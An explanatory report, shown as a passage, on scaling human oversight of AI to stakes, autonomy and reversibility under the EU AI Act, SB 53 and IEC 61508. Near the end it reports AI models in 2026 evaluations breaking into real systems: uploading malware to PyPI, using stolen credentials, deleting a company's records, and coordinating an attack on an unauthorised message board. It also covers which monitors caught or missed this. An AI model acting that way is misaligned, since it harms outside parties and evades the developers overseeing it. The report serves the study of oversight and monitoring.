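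These figures are invented, and the result would reverse if the reviewer could still notice more than 72% of the dangers while reading everything. In that case, sending everything would be safer. A company can measure the reviewer's detection rate by occasionally inserting fake dangerous actions that can't do any damage and counting how many the reviewer stops. If the rate drops as the workload grows, the company should send fewer actions or hire more reviewers. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals.

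Reviewers can also do harm by overruling a system that was right. Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of those errors but also reverses 2% of the 980 correct decisions leaves about 30 wrong decisions. Whether this is worse overall depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In deployment A, a reviewer who wrongly reopens a claim causes an unnecessary review, while a wrong closure costs the claimant $400. A reviewer can more easily add more errors than they remove when the model is more accurate, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions to reverse.

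### What compliance costs under the EU AI Act

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it estimated that a typical high-risk system would cost about €170,000 to supply. Meeting the Act's requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and verifying compliance could add another €3,000 to €7,500. The organisations using the system would also spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight, where appropriate.

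Three months later, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, published far higher figures. Benjamin Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, and that a small or medium-sized business that deployed a high-risk system could pay up to €400,000.

In *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act*, Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021) disputed both figures. Renda had worked on the study behind the Commission's estimates, which Mueller had also used. They objected that the €31 billion figure applied the costs of high-risk systems to AI in general, and assumed that companies were already doing none of the required work. Most of the €400,000 was the cost of setting up a quality management system, the procedures a firm uses to control how it makes its products.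 The Commission's study had put that cost at €193,000 to €330,000 for a firm starting from nothing, but many firms already have such a system.

Much of the disagreement over the cost to a single firm is therefore about how much the firm already does. A medical device maker with an established quality system might pay close to the Commission's figure, while a startup might pay many times more. Nobody can yet check either estimate against experience, because most of the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027.

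The Commission's allowance for human oversight would pay for very little review of each decision in a large deployment. At an assumed €40 an hour, €5,000 to €8,000 buys 125 to 200 hours a year. If the office in deployment A spread 200 hours across its 300,000 closures, each would get 2.4 seconds. The same budget would allow 25 to 40 minutes on each of 300 randomly chosen closures, a large enough sample to notice an error rate of 1% or more.

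## Stakes: how severity and reach set the level of duty

How much a 1% error rate matters depends on the stakes. People who say that an AI system has high stakes can mean at least four things:

- Severity: a failure would badly hurt each person or company it affects.
- Reach: failures could affect many people.
- Rights: the system affects something people are entitled to, such as equal treatment or a benefit.
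- Joint failure: a single cause could make many cases go wrong at once.

The three deployments rank differently on each. Suppose the company in B runs an online shop, and the disaster in C would cost 50 million people an average of $2,000 each. These details are invented, like all the figures for the deployments.

| Meaning of stakes | Highest | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | B: $5 million, mostly to one company | C: $2,000 per person on average | A: $400 per claimant |
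| Reach | C: 50 million people | A: 3,000 claimants a year for each percentage point of wrong closures | B: one company and its customers |
| Rights | A: a wrong closure can deny people money they are owed | C: a disaster could cut off hospitals, but everyday use rarely decides what anyone is entitled to | B: a lost order rarely affects anyone's rights |
| Joint failure | C: one attack could hit every user of the same software | A: a faulty update could affect every claim | B: one agent works in one company |

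A regulator who cares most about rights would start with A, while one who cares most about severity would start with B.

Joint failure is easy to overlook because it needn't change the expected loss. Suppose the model in A wrongly closes 1% of claims, each independently of the others. The office can expect about 3,000 wrong closures a year, and the number will almost always be between 2,800 and 3,200. Now suppose instead that the model normally makes no errors, but each year there is a 1% chance of a faulty update that makes it wrongly close all 300,000 claims. The average is still 3,000 wrong closures, or $1.2 million, a year. But in a year with a faulty update, claimants lose $120 million, and if they all appeal to an office that can hear 10,000 appeals a year, the last claimant waits 30 years.

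A fault that large is at least easy to spot. If the office spreads 300 rechecks a year over 250 working days, it checks one or more closures each day and discovers the fault after about 1,200 wrong closures. If it does them all at the end of the year, it could discover the fault only after 300,000.

### The AI Act's categories

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by what they are for. The European Commission lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who can get a loan. For some other systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI. Most systems have no specific duties beyond that.

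These categories give a lot of weight to rights. Deployment A probably counts as high-risk because it affects access to a public service, even though each mistake costs only $400. One mistake in Deployment B could cost $5 million, but that deployment probably doesn't count as high-risk because maintaining an online shop's software isn't a listed use.

The duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

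| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models, banned practices and transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as scoring exams |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

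Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which could have made compliance much more expensive. The European Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards by April 2025, then by August 2025, but they missed both deadlines. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they postpone excessive demands on high-risk systems without removing them. This is somewhat too harsh, since the Omnibus also lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system, an option previously limited to the smallest firms. For a startup, that system could be the largest cost of compliance. But a firm that thinks the remaining duties are too heavy for its product gains only a delay.

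### A threshold measured in computing

Deployment C falls under the separate rules for general-purpose models. The heavier of these rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. In the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Engineers often estimate this number with a rule of thumb:

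training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training text

A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text would need about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold.

The number of operations used to train a model is a stand-in for how capable the model is, which affects how much harm it could do or help someone else do. The number doesn't measure severity, reach, rights or joint failure. Its main advantage is that a provider can estimate it before training starts.

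The code of practice's drafters warned in July 2025 that the threshold would soon catch too many models. They suggested updating it, adding thresholds based on capability, and giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption. Providers can already contest it by showing that their model's capabilities don't pose a systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on local firms.

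The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of it among the year's priorities. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold within months. The Act's text of 27 July still sets it at 10^25 floating-point operations.

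Raising the threshold would spare firms whose models are far behind the best, but a model doesn't get worse at writing malware when a better one comes out. It may make less difference, though, because one more model adds little danger if anyone can download an equally capable one. The code already applies this reasoning to theft by exempting providers from its security rules for any model less capable than one the public can download.

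### What the code asks of the most capable models

Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Following the code is one way to comply. According to the copy of the code in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, every provider that signs up must assess at least four risks:

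- attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials
- people losing control of the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable (CSET, 2025). But they must do so in advance, by defining measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and they must leave a safety margin. These requirements make it harder for a provider to relax its standard just before a release.

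The code's guideline of at least 20 business days for most evaluations applies equally to a model that has barely passed the threshold and to the most capable model in the world. Evaluators should get more time if the risk or a new method calls for it, but the code has no guideline for how much. METR's study at Anthropic took eleven weeks, though it was broader than most evaluations.

A provider of a "similarly safe or safer" model is exempt from having outsiders evaluate it before release. The provider also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards, publish a summary of its report on the model, or update that report every six months. The "safe reference model" used for comparison can be one that was already on the market when the code came out in July 2025, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Such a model may never have gone through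 the code's full process.

Small differences could also add up. The code lets providers ignore minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk, and it doesn't clearly stop them from using one exempt model as the reference for the next. If a provider did this ten times, with a 2% higher score each time, the last model would score 22% higher than the one that outsiders had evaluated. Regulators could prevent this by requiring providers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders evaluated.

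The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend more directly on the stakes:

| What the model contributed to | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

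These reporting deadlines put reach and joint failure ahead of severity: a provider has two days to report lasting damage to a power grid but ten to report a death. Violations of rights, which matter a great deal in the AI Act's categories, come last. This order makes sense for emergency reports, because a cyberattack can spread within hours, but it would be a poor guide to how much testing a system needs before release.

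### California's thresholds for catastrophe

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. It places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, which must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. It uses the level of harm to decide which risks developers must address.

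SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

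The single-incident rule excludes harm that builds up through many small failures. Deployment A falls far short of the financial threshold even in its worst year, when 300,000 people lose a total of $120 million. The $100 billion disaster in C is a hundred times the threshold, but it might not count either, because if a malicious person closely directed the model throughout a cyberattack, the model arguably would not have acted without human oversight.

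### Levels that set a failure rate

Industrial safety turns stakes into duties more directly. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safeguards, such as a system that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Engineers estimate how likely and how severe an accident would be without the safeguard, and use that to work out how reliable the safeguard has to be. They give it one of four safety integrity levels, each allowing roughly a tenth as many dangerous failures as the level below.

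| Safety integrity level | Chance that a rarely used safeguard fails when needed | Dangerous failures per hour for a safeguard in constant use | Clean trials needed to show the chance is below the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 | About 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1 million | About 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million | About 3,000 |
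| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million | About 30,000 |

The last column, which is not part of the standard, applies the rule of three at 95% confidence to the chance of failure when needed. By this calculation, each extra level takes about ten times as much testing.

Suppose the agent in B has a 50% yearly chance of making a disastrous error, and software that blocks such errors misses one in 50. The yearly chance of an accident is then 1%, and the software's reliability is in the range for level 1. If the company wants to reduce that chance to 0.1%, it can calculate how often the software may fail:

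allowed failure rate = acceptable yearly chance of an accident ÷ yearly chance of a disastrous error = 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 1 in 500

That requires level 2. If the accident would cost $50 million instead of $5 million, the company would have to make it ten times rarer to keep the same expected loss. The software could then miss only one error in 5,000, which requires level 3.

This is more precise than the AI Act's categories, because a tenfold increase in severity calls for a definite increase in reliability. For software, though, IEC 61508 recommends stricter design and testing methods at each higher level rather than requiring engineers to prove a failure rate. An AI agent like the one in B is even harder to certify, because its accidents are too rare to measure in ordinary trials. The levels are more useful for the simple safeguards around an agent, such as a program that blocks deletions, than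 for the agent itself.

### Staying just below the line

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. The provider of the model with 100 billion parameters could avoid the EU's presumption by training it on 16 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion. It would give up 6% of the training text, and the model would probably be almost as capable. The reverse seems to have happened in Utah, where some plaintiffs probably inflated their claims to get into a tier with more discovery.

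Deadlines create a similar incentive. Under the Omnibus, a company that puts a high-risk system on the market before the new duties apply can generally keep selling it without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company might therefore rush its release and put off improvements, including safety improvements.

Regulators can limit this if they have the power to consider more than the compute threshold. The Commission can decide that a model below 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk because its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, a company can't get a system out of the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer who can't overturn its output. But officials have to notice such cases first, and the code's drafters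 thought the AI Office had too few people for this. They wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and they wanted a separate team to follow the latest developments in AI.

### Dangerous failures in harmless-looking uses

Categories based on purpose can miss systems whose purpose looks harmless but whose failures could cause serious harm. If the coding agent in B worked on a hospital's prescription records, a mistake could be fatal, but the agent's purpose would still be to maintain software. The Omnibus worsened this problem by narrowing the definition of a safety component, one of the things that can make a system high-risk. Whether a system has a safety function now depends on the provider's stated purpose, and systems meant only for automation, efficiency or convenience don't have one. The high-risk duties might therefore not apply to the hospital's agent.

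Lawmakers changed the definition because they reasonably worried that the old one would treat too many systems as high-risk, including some that merely operate inside a regulated product. But they could have excluded those systems by asking what would happen if each one failed. That test would exclude software that adjusts the brightness of a ventilator's screen but include an agent that can delete prescriptions.

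### When tiers are worth their mistakes

With fixed tiers, a company can usually find out its duties before it builds anything, and has less to argue about afterwards. Utah's tiers, for example, led to few court disputes over extra discovery. But tiers are predictable only if lawmakers don't change them. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 learned only weeks beforehand that the high-risk duties would not apply, and a new computing threshold could disrupt other companies' plans. The code's drafters proposed reviewing it at regular intervals, such as every two years, so that providers would know when to expect changes. The Commission could review the threshold on a schedule too.

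Tiers are also cheap to apply. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 10,000 deployments need a decision about oversight. A full assessment would cost $20,000 per deployment, while checking which tier it belongs in would cost $500. Using tiers instead of full assessments would save $195 million. If 2% of deployments ended up in the wrong tier, tiers would still be worth using unless the average mistake cost more than $975,000.

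Putting deployments like B in the wrong tier is affordable. Even if each mistake left B's entire expected loss of $50,000 a year in place, 200 mistakes would cost $10 million a year. But each deployment like C has an expected loss of $10 million a year, so 20 mistakes could cost $200 million a year and wipe out the savings. Regulators can therefore rely on tiers for most deployments, but should individually assess the few that could cause a disaster.

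## Autonomy: oversight when no one decides each step

Two deployments with the same stakes can need very different oversight if a person approves every step in one and nobody does in the other. A practical measure of autonomy is how much a person still decides. At one extreme, a person decides each action. With more autonomy, the system acts by itself and a person decides only the exceptions, such as payments above a limit. At the other extreme, a person sets the goal and the system decides everything else. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the freedom to choose how to reach the goal "solution autonomy". They warn that an agent with this freedom can act in ways its user neither wanted nor expected, even though the user chose the goal.

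Autonomy is different from capability, which is how well a system can do a task, and from permissions, which are what it can reach and change. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day with nobody watching. It has a lot of autonomy and almost no permissions. Another agent might have many tools but keep asking its user what to do. The company in deployment B can adjust each of the three separately, by buying a better model, removing the agent's write access, or having an engineer approve each deletion.

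### A scale with five levels

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role that the user still plays. The last column applies them to deployment B.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The coding agent in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and asks for help when needed | Drafts single commands for an engineer |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Splits a list of repairs with an engineer |
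| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads | Plans a database upgrade and asks which records matter most |
| 4 | Approver | Helps when the agent is stuck and approves consequential actions | Works alone but asks before deleting data |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and switch the agent off | Works alone and deletes data without asking |

Engineers have used scales like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, traces the idea to a ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists rival scales for AI agents, including some that measure how well the agent performs tasks and others that describe the agent's role instead of the user's. A scale based on performance would rate B's agent higher after a model upgrade, even if an engineer still approved every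 action. The user's role is a better guide to oversight because it shows which checks remain.

The five levels describe how developers design an agent, which may differ from how people use it. If a user approves every request without reading it, a level 4 agent is about as risky as a level 5 agent. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about company safety frameworks that treat an agent as safer because it can't complete a dangerous task alone, even when it needs only one simple approval.

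A single agent can also work at several levels. B's agent might read logs at level 5 and delete data at level 4, so the company should set a level for each kind of action.

### How much autonomy people grant

People tend to give an agent more autonomy as they get used to it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, though the median stretch was still about 45 seconds.

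Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had switched from approving actions to watching for trouble. This is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections, or to stop the agent when it was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons show that users were paying attention to the quality of the work, but they are weaker evidence that users would have noticed a dangerous command.

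Anthropic also studied almost a million actions by agents its customers had built. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex, so harder work got less oversight. The figures are uncertain because Claude classified the actions, Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand, and some customers may have had checks that Anthropic couldn't see.

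Anthropic argues that users give models less autonomy than the models can handle. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But a company wouldn't normally let an employee work unsupervised on live systems just because half of their long projects succeed. The case for more autonomy depends on what happens when the model fails, which the estimate doesn't measure.

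### Why approving each action stops working

Autonomy increases the need for oversight because it removes a chance to stop mistakes. If an engineer approves every action, a bad one causes harm only when the engineer misses it. If nobody does, the mistake takes effect immediately and the agent may build on it. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step. Its chance of making at least one in a 50-step task is

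1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 40%

If a person checks the work every ten steps, each stretch still has about a 10% chance of containing a mistake, but the person can correct it before the agent builds much on it.

Unfortunately, the more an agent does, the less practical it is to approve each action. In deployment B, a reviewer who has to open the files and work out what a command would do might need three minutes per action instead of one:

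2,000 actions × 3 minutes = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours a day

One person working an eight-hour day could approve 160 actions, which would slow the agent to 8% of its normal pace. To keep up, the company would need 13 reviewers every day. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, they would cost about $1.8 million a year to protect against an expected loss of $50,000.

Now suppose that only 2% of the actions can't be undone. Most of these are e-mails to customers, with an occasional deletion. The company could have a person approve only those:

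40 actions × 3 minutes = 120 minutes = 2 hours a day

This costs $36,500 a year. Under cost-benefit balancing, the company would have to pay for it only if it prevented at least 73% of the expected loss. Under gross disproportion with a factor of 2, the threshold would be 36.5%. Either reduction is possible if nearly all of the danger is in those 40 actions and the company identifies them correctly.

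### What can replace approval

The simplest replacement is to limit the agent's permissions. If B's agent can't reach the backups, nobody has to check whether it is about to delete them. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes listing everything an application's agents may do and having separate software enforce the list, so that the limits don't depend on an agent's self-restraint. But permissions can't prevent every misuse of access that an agent needs. For example, an agent that has to delete old records can still delete the wrong ones.

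Automated monitoring can catch some of those mistakes. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated check the default for most Claude Code subscribers. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a classifier examines each action and tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person.

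Anthropic compared the classifier with human approval in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, each tester saw one request to run a clearly dangerous command.

| | Dangerous commands blocked | Dangerous commands missed |
|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 (13.6%) | 910 |
| Automated check | 937 (89%) | 116 |

The testers blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. So if a person had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, both would still have missed 110.

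The testers may have been less careful than engineers working on their own company's systems, since they were in a test environment and had little to lose. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because longer uninterrupted work makes its product more useful. Still, the gap is very large, and approval fatigue widened it as sessions went on. The classifier missed about one dangerous command in nine, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. That advice covers some of the work in deployment B.

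Reviewing work in batches takes less time than approving each action. Suppose the agent's other 1,960 daily actions belong to 49 tasks of 40 actions each. An engineer who spends five minutes on each finished task needs about four hours a day. The engineer can also see the actions' combined effect, which is hard to judge from a single command. But the review happens after the agent has acted, so it suits only actions the company can reverse.

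The company can also have people decide at set points, such as before a task starts or before data leaves the company. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. Some users probably reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous, but users do seem to read plans more carefully than permission requests. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent may not reliably know which actions are consequential enough to need approval. The company in B should therefore have separate software pause the agent for approval before any action on a fixed list, rather than rely on the agent to ask.

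### What Article 14 requires

Although Article 14 of the AI Act ties human oversight to a high-risk system's level of autonomy, it doesn't require a person to approve each action. In the European Commission's text, the provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

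- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

These abilities are required only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider can argue that some of them matter less for its system. A high-risk agent at level 5 would probably still fall short, because its user can switch it off but can't otherwise change what it does.

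A stop button is also less useful when the system is fast. If B's agent works around the clock, it takes an action about every 43 seconds. An engineer who needs three minutes to understand a warning will let about four more actions through before pressing the button. Software that pauses such an agent automatically is a better safeguard.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the Act never defines "agent", although its definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy". As of early 2026, the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

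Article 14 is much more precise about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must confirm it separately. Suppose that one reviewer would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. If the two reviewers make their mistakes independently, both will wrongly confirm a false match only 4% of the time:

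0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Out of 1,000 false matches, 40 would get through instead of 200. The benefit is smaller if both reviewers trust the software too much or are misled by the same blurry photograph. The second check also takes more staff time and gives reviewers another chance to reject a correct match.

The two-person check is a minimum requirement that applies however its burden compares with its benefit. The article exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if EU or national law considers the check "disproportionate". A small border post may not have two trained officers on every shift, but a false match at a border or in a police investigation can lead to someone's detention, so a second opinion is especially valuable in these uses.

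Article 14 doesn't say how lawmakers should decide whether the check is disproportionate, and it doesn't require a substitute. Like a litigant who objects to the cost of discovery, a government that wants to waive the check should have to give figures, such as how many matches its officers handle, how long a second check takes and how often it catches a mistake.

### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

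A company can change how much autonomy it gives an agent over time. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability, rather than granting more autonomy by default. The company in B could sensibly start by requiring approval for many actions, then require it for fewer as evidence of reliability accumulates.

The main objection is that a clean record on easy tasks says little about hard ones. Suppose B's agent completes 3,000 actions without a mistake. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that the overall failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But if only 2% of those actions were irreversible, the record contains just 60 of them, and the limit for irreversible actions is

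3 ÷ 60 = 5%

At 40 irreversible actions a day, a 5% failure rate would mean two serious mistakes a day. To bring the limit down to 1 in 1,000, the company would need 3,000 irreversible actions without a failure, which would take 75 days. Approving them all would take 150 hours and cost $7,500, a reasonable price for the evidence. Even a rate just under 1 in 1,000 would mean a mistake about every 25 days, so the company might decide to keep approving deletions permanently.

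The company should also judge the agent by what it tried to do. If reviewers stopped ten bad deletions during the trial, the database would be intact, but those ten attempts should still count against the agent.

A record can also go out of date. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body test each agent and issue an "autonomy certificate" setting the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. Each certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and environment, so a developer who gave the agent a new tool for changing databases, for example, would have to renew it. This would stop a company from using a good record in one job to justify autonomy in a riskier one. Certificates would work less well if the certifiers were wrong about the environment in which they tested the agent.

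### Evaluations that reached real systems

AI developers made that kind of mistake several times in 2026. Feng and colleagues suggest that level 5 agents may be justified in a closed environment where their actions can't affect the outside world. Developers often rely on such environments when they test a model's hacking skills. They give the model a practice target and let it work for hours without anyone approving its actions.

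On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into real systems during such tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. By September, Anthropic had identified four incidents, in which models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run. The models were told they had no internet access, and they ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's released models.

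In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but later concluded that the models had also behaved badly. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence to the contrary. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the internet was real, it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, which supports the objection that a model can earn autonomy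 by doing well on many tests that never include the situation in which it fails.

In a separate incident in July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

In both companies' incidents, developers chose a level of oversight based on the belief that their agents couldn't reach outsiders. The stakes therefore looked close to zero, and hours of unsupervised work seemed acceptable. The developers needed to test the barrier, for instance by trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment before each run. This takes almost no time compared with reviewing 30 hours of a model's work.

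Developers also need monitoring in case the barrier fails. Anthropic found one of its four incidents in August, about seven months after it happened and after a first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company now uses a classifier to detect unexpected internet access and attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

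The effectiveness of oversight also depends on which monitor is used. When Anthropic tested its monitors on three of the incidents, the new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, while the check used in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. This is a good reason to have at least one monitor judge what an agent does and which systems it contacts, without relying on the agent's explanation.

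In October, Anthropic went further and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had shown dangerous behaviour, including targeting government websites. The suspension protects outsiders even if a monitor fails, but it makes the tests less realistic. Anthropic could test its models on offline copies of websites, but a model that recognises a copy may behave better than it would on the real site.

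## Reversibility: what can be undone, how fast and at what cost

If a company can undo an agent's mistakes, it can let the agent do more without asking. But people often call an action reversible without checking what reversing it would involve. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests that there may be no clear line between reversible and irreversible effects, and that the better question is what it costs to reverse one. People can restore a lost forest, for example, but sometimes at a prohibitive price. For AI oversight, cost is one of four questions to ask about an effect:

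- Can anyone undo it?
- What would that cost, including the harm in the meantime?
- By what deadline would they have to act?
- Will anyone notice before the deadline?

| Effect | Can anyone undo it? | At what cost? | By when? | Will anyone notice in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a database that has a backup | Yes, except for changes since the last backup | Staff time and some downtime | Before the backup expires | Almost certainly, if people use the database every day |
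| An agent pays the wrong person | Sometimes, if the bank or the recipient cooperates | Staff time, fees and perhaps a lawsuit | Before the recipient spends the money | Only if someone checks the accounts or the right payee complains |
| An office wrongly refuses a benefit | Partly: the office can pay the arrears but can't undo an eviction | An appeal, and hardship until it succeeds | Before the time limit for appeals | Only if the claimant realises the refusal was wrong |
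| A provider publishes a model's weights | No, once other people have copies | No amount is enough | Before the first download | Perhaps not, since a dangerous ability may come to light later |
| A system's error kills someone | No | No amount is enough | Before the error takes effect | Only if someone checks beforehand |

Whether an action can be undone, how fast and at what cost can change simply because time passes. A company may be able to stop a mistaken payment within minutes but have no way to recover it a week later.

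A provider can switch off a model that it runs on its own computers, but if it publishes the model's weights (its parameters), it can't get the copies back. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) warn that the risks then spread across borders irreversibly and that users can remove the safeguards relatively easily.

Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, also counts a loss as irreparable when something can be done about it but "it is not enough". By this definition, a death is irreparable even though a court can order compensation for the family.

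Existing rules cover some of these questions. The EU's code of practice, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, describes a risk as difficult to reverse if repair would take extraordinary effort, resources or time. That description doesn't cover whether anyone would notice the harm while repair was still possible. Canada's government also scores reversibility when it rates its own automated systems.

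### Errors that nobody notices

If nobody notices a reversible error, its victims are no better off than if it were irreversible. The harm that remains is

original harm × (1 − chance that someone notices in time × share of the harm that repair removes)

If the chance of noticing is zero, all the harm remains, however good the repair would have been.

Suppose the model in deployment A wrongly closes 1% of claims, so that 3,000 people lose $400 each, and only 20% of them notice and appeal. Even if every appeal succeeds and restores the full $400, the other 2,400 people lose $960,000 a year. A faster appeals process wouldn't help them. A clear letter to each of the 300,000 claimants might. At $1 a letter, the office would spend $300,000, and if the share who appeal rose to 60%, claimants would recover another $480,000. That leaves $180,000 to pay for hearing the extra appeals, some of which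 would come from people whose claims the model had closed correctly. (All these figures are invented.)

Quiet errors can also outlast a backup. If the agent in deployment B deletes the customer database, the website stops working and someone notices within minutes. If it mixes up a few hundred delivery addresses, the website keeps running, and each new backup contains the wrong addresses. Suppose staff have a 5% chance of noticing on any given day. The chance that they notice while the company still has a clean backup is:

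| How long the company keeps backups | Chance of noticing in time |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% |
| 30 days | 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79% |
| 90 days | 1 − 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 99% |

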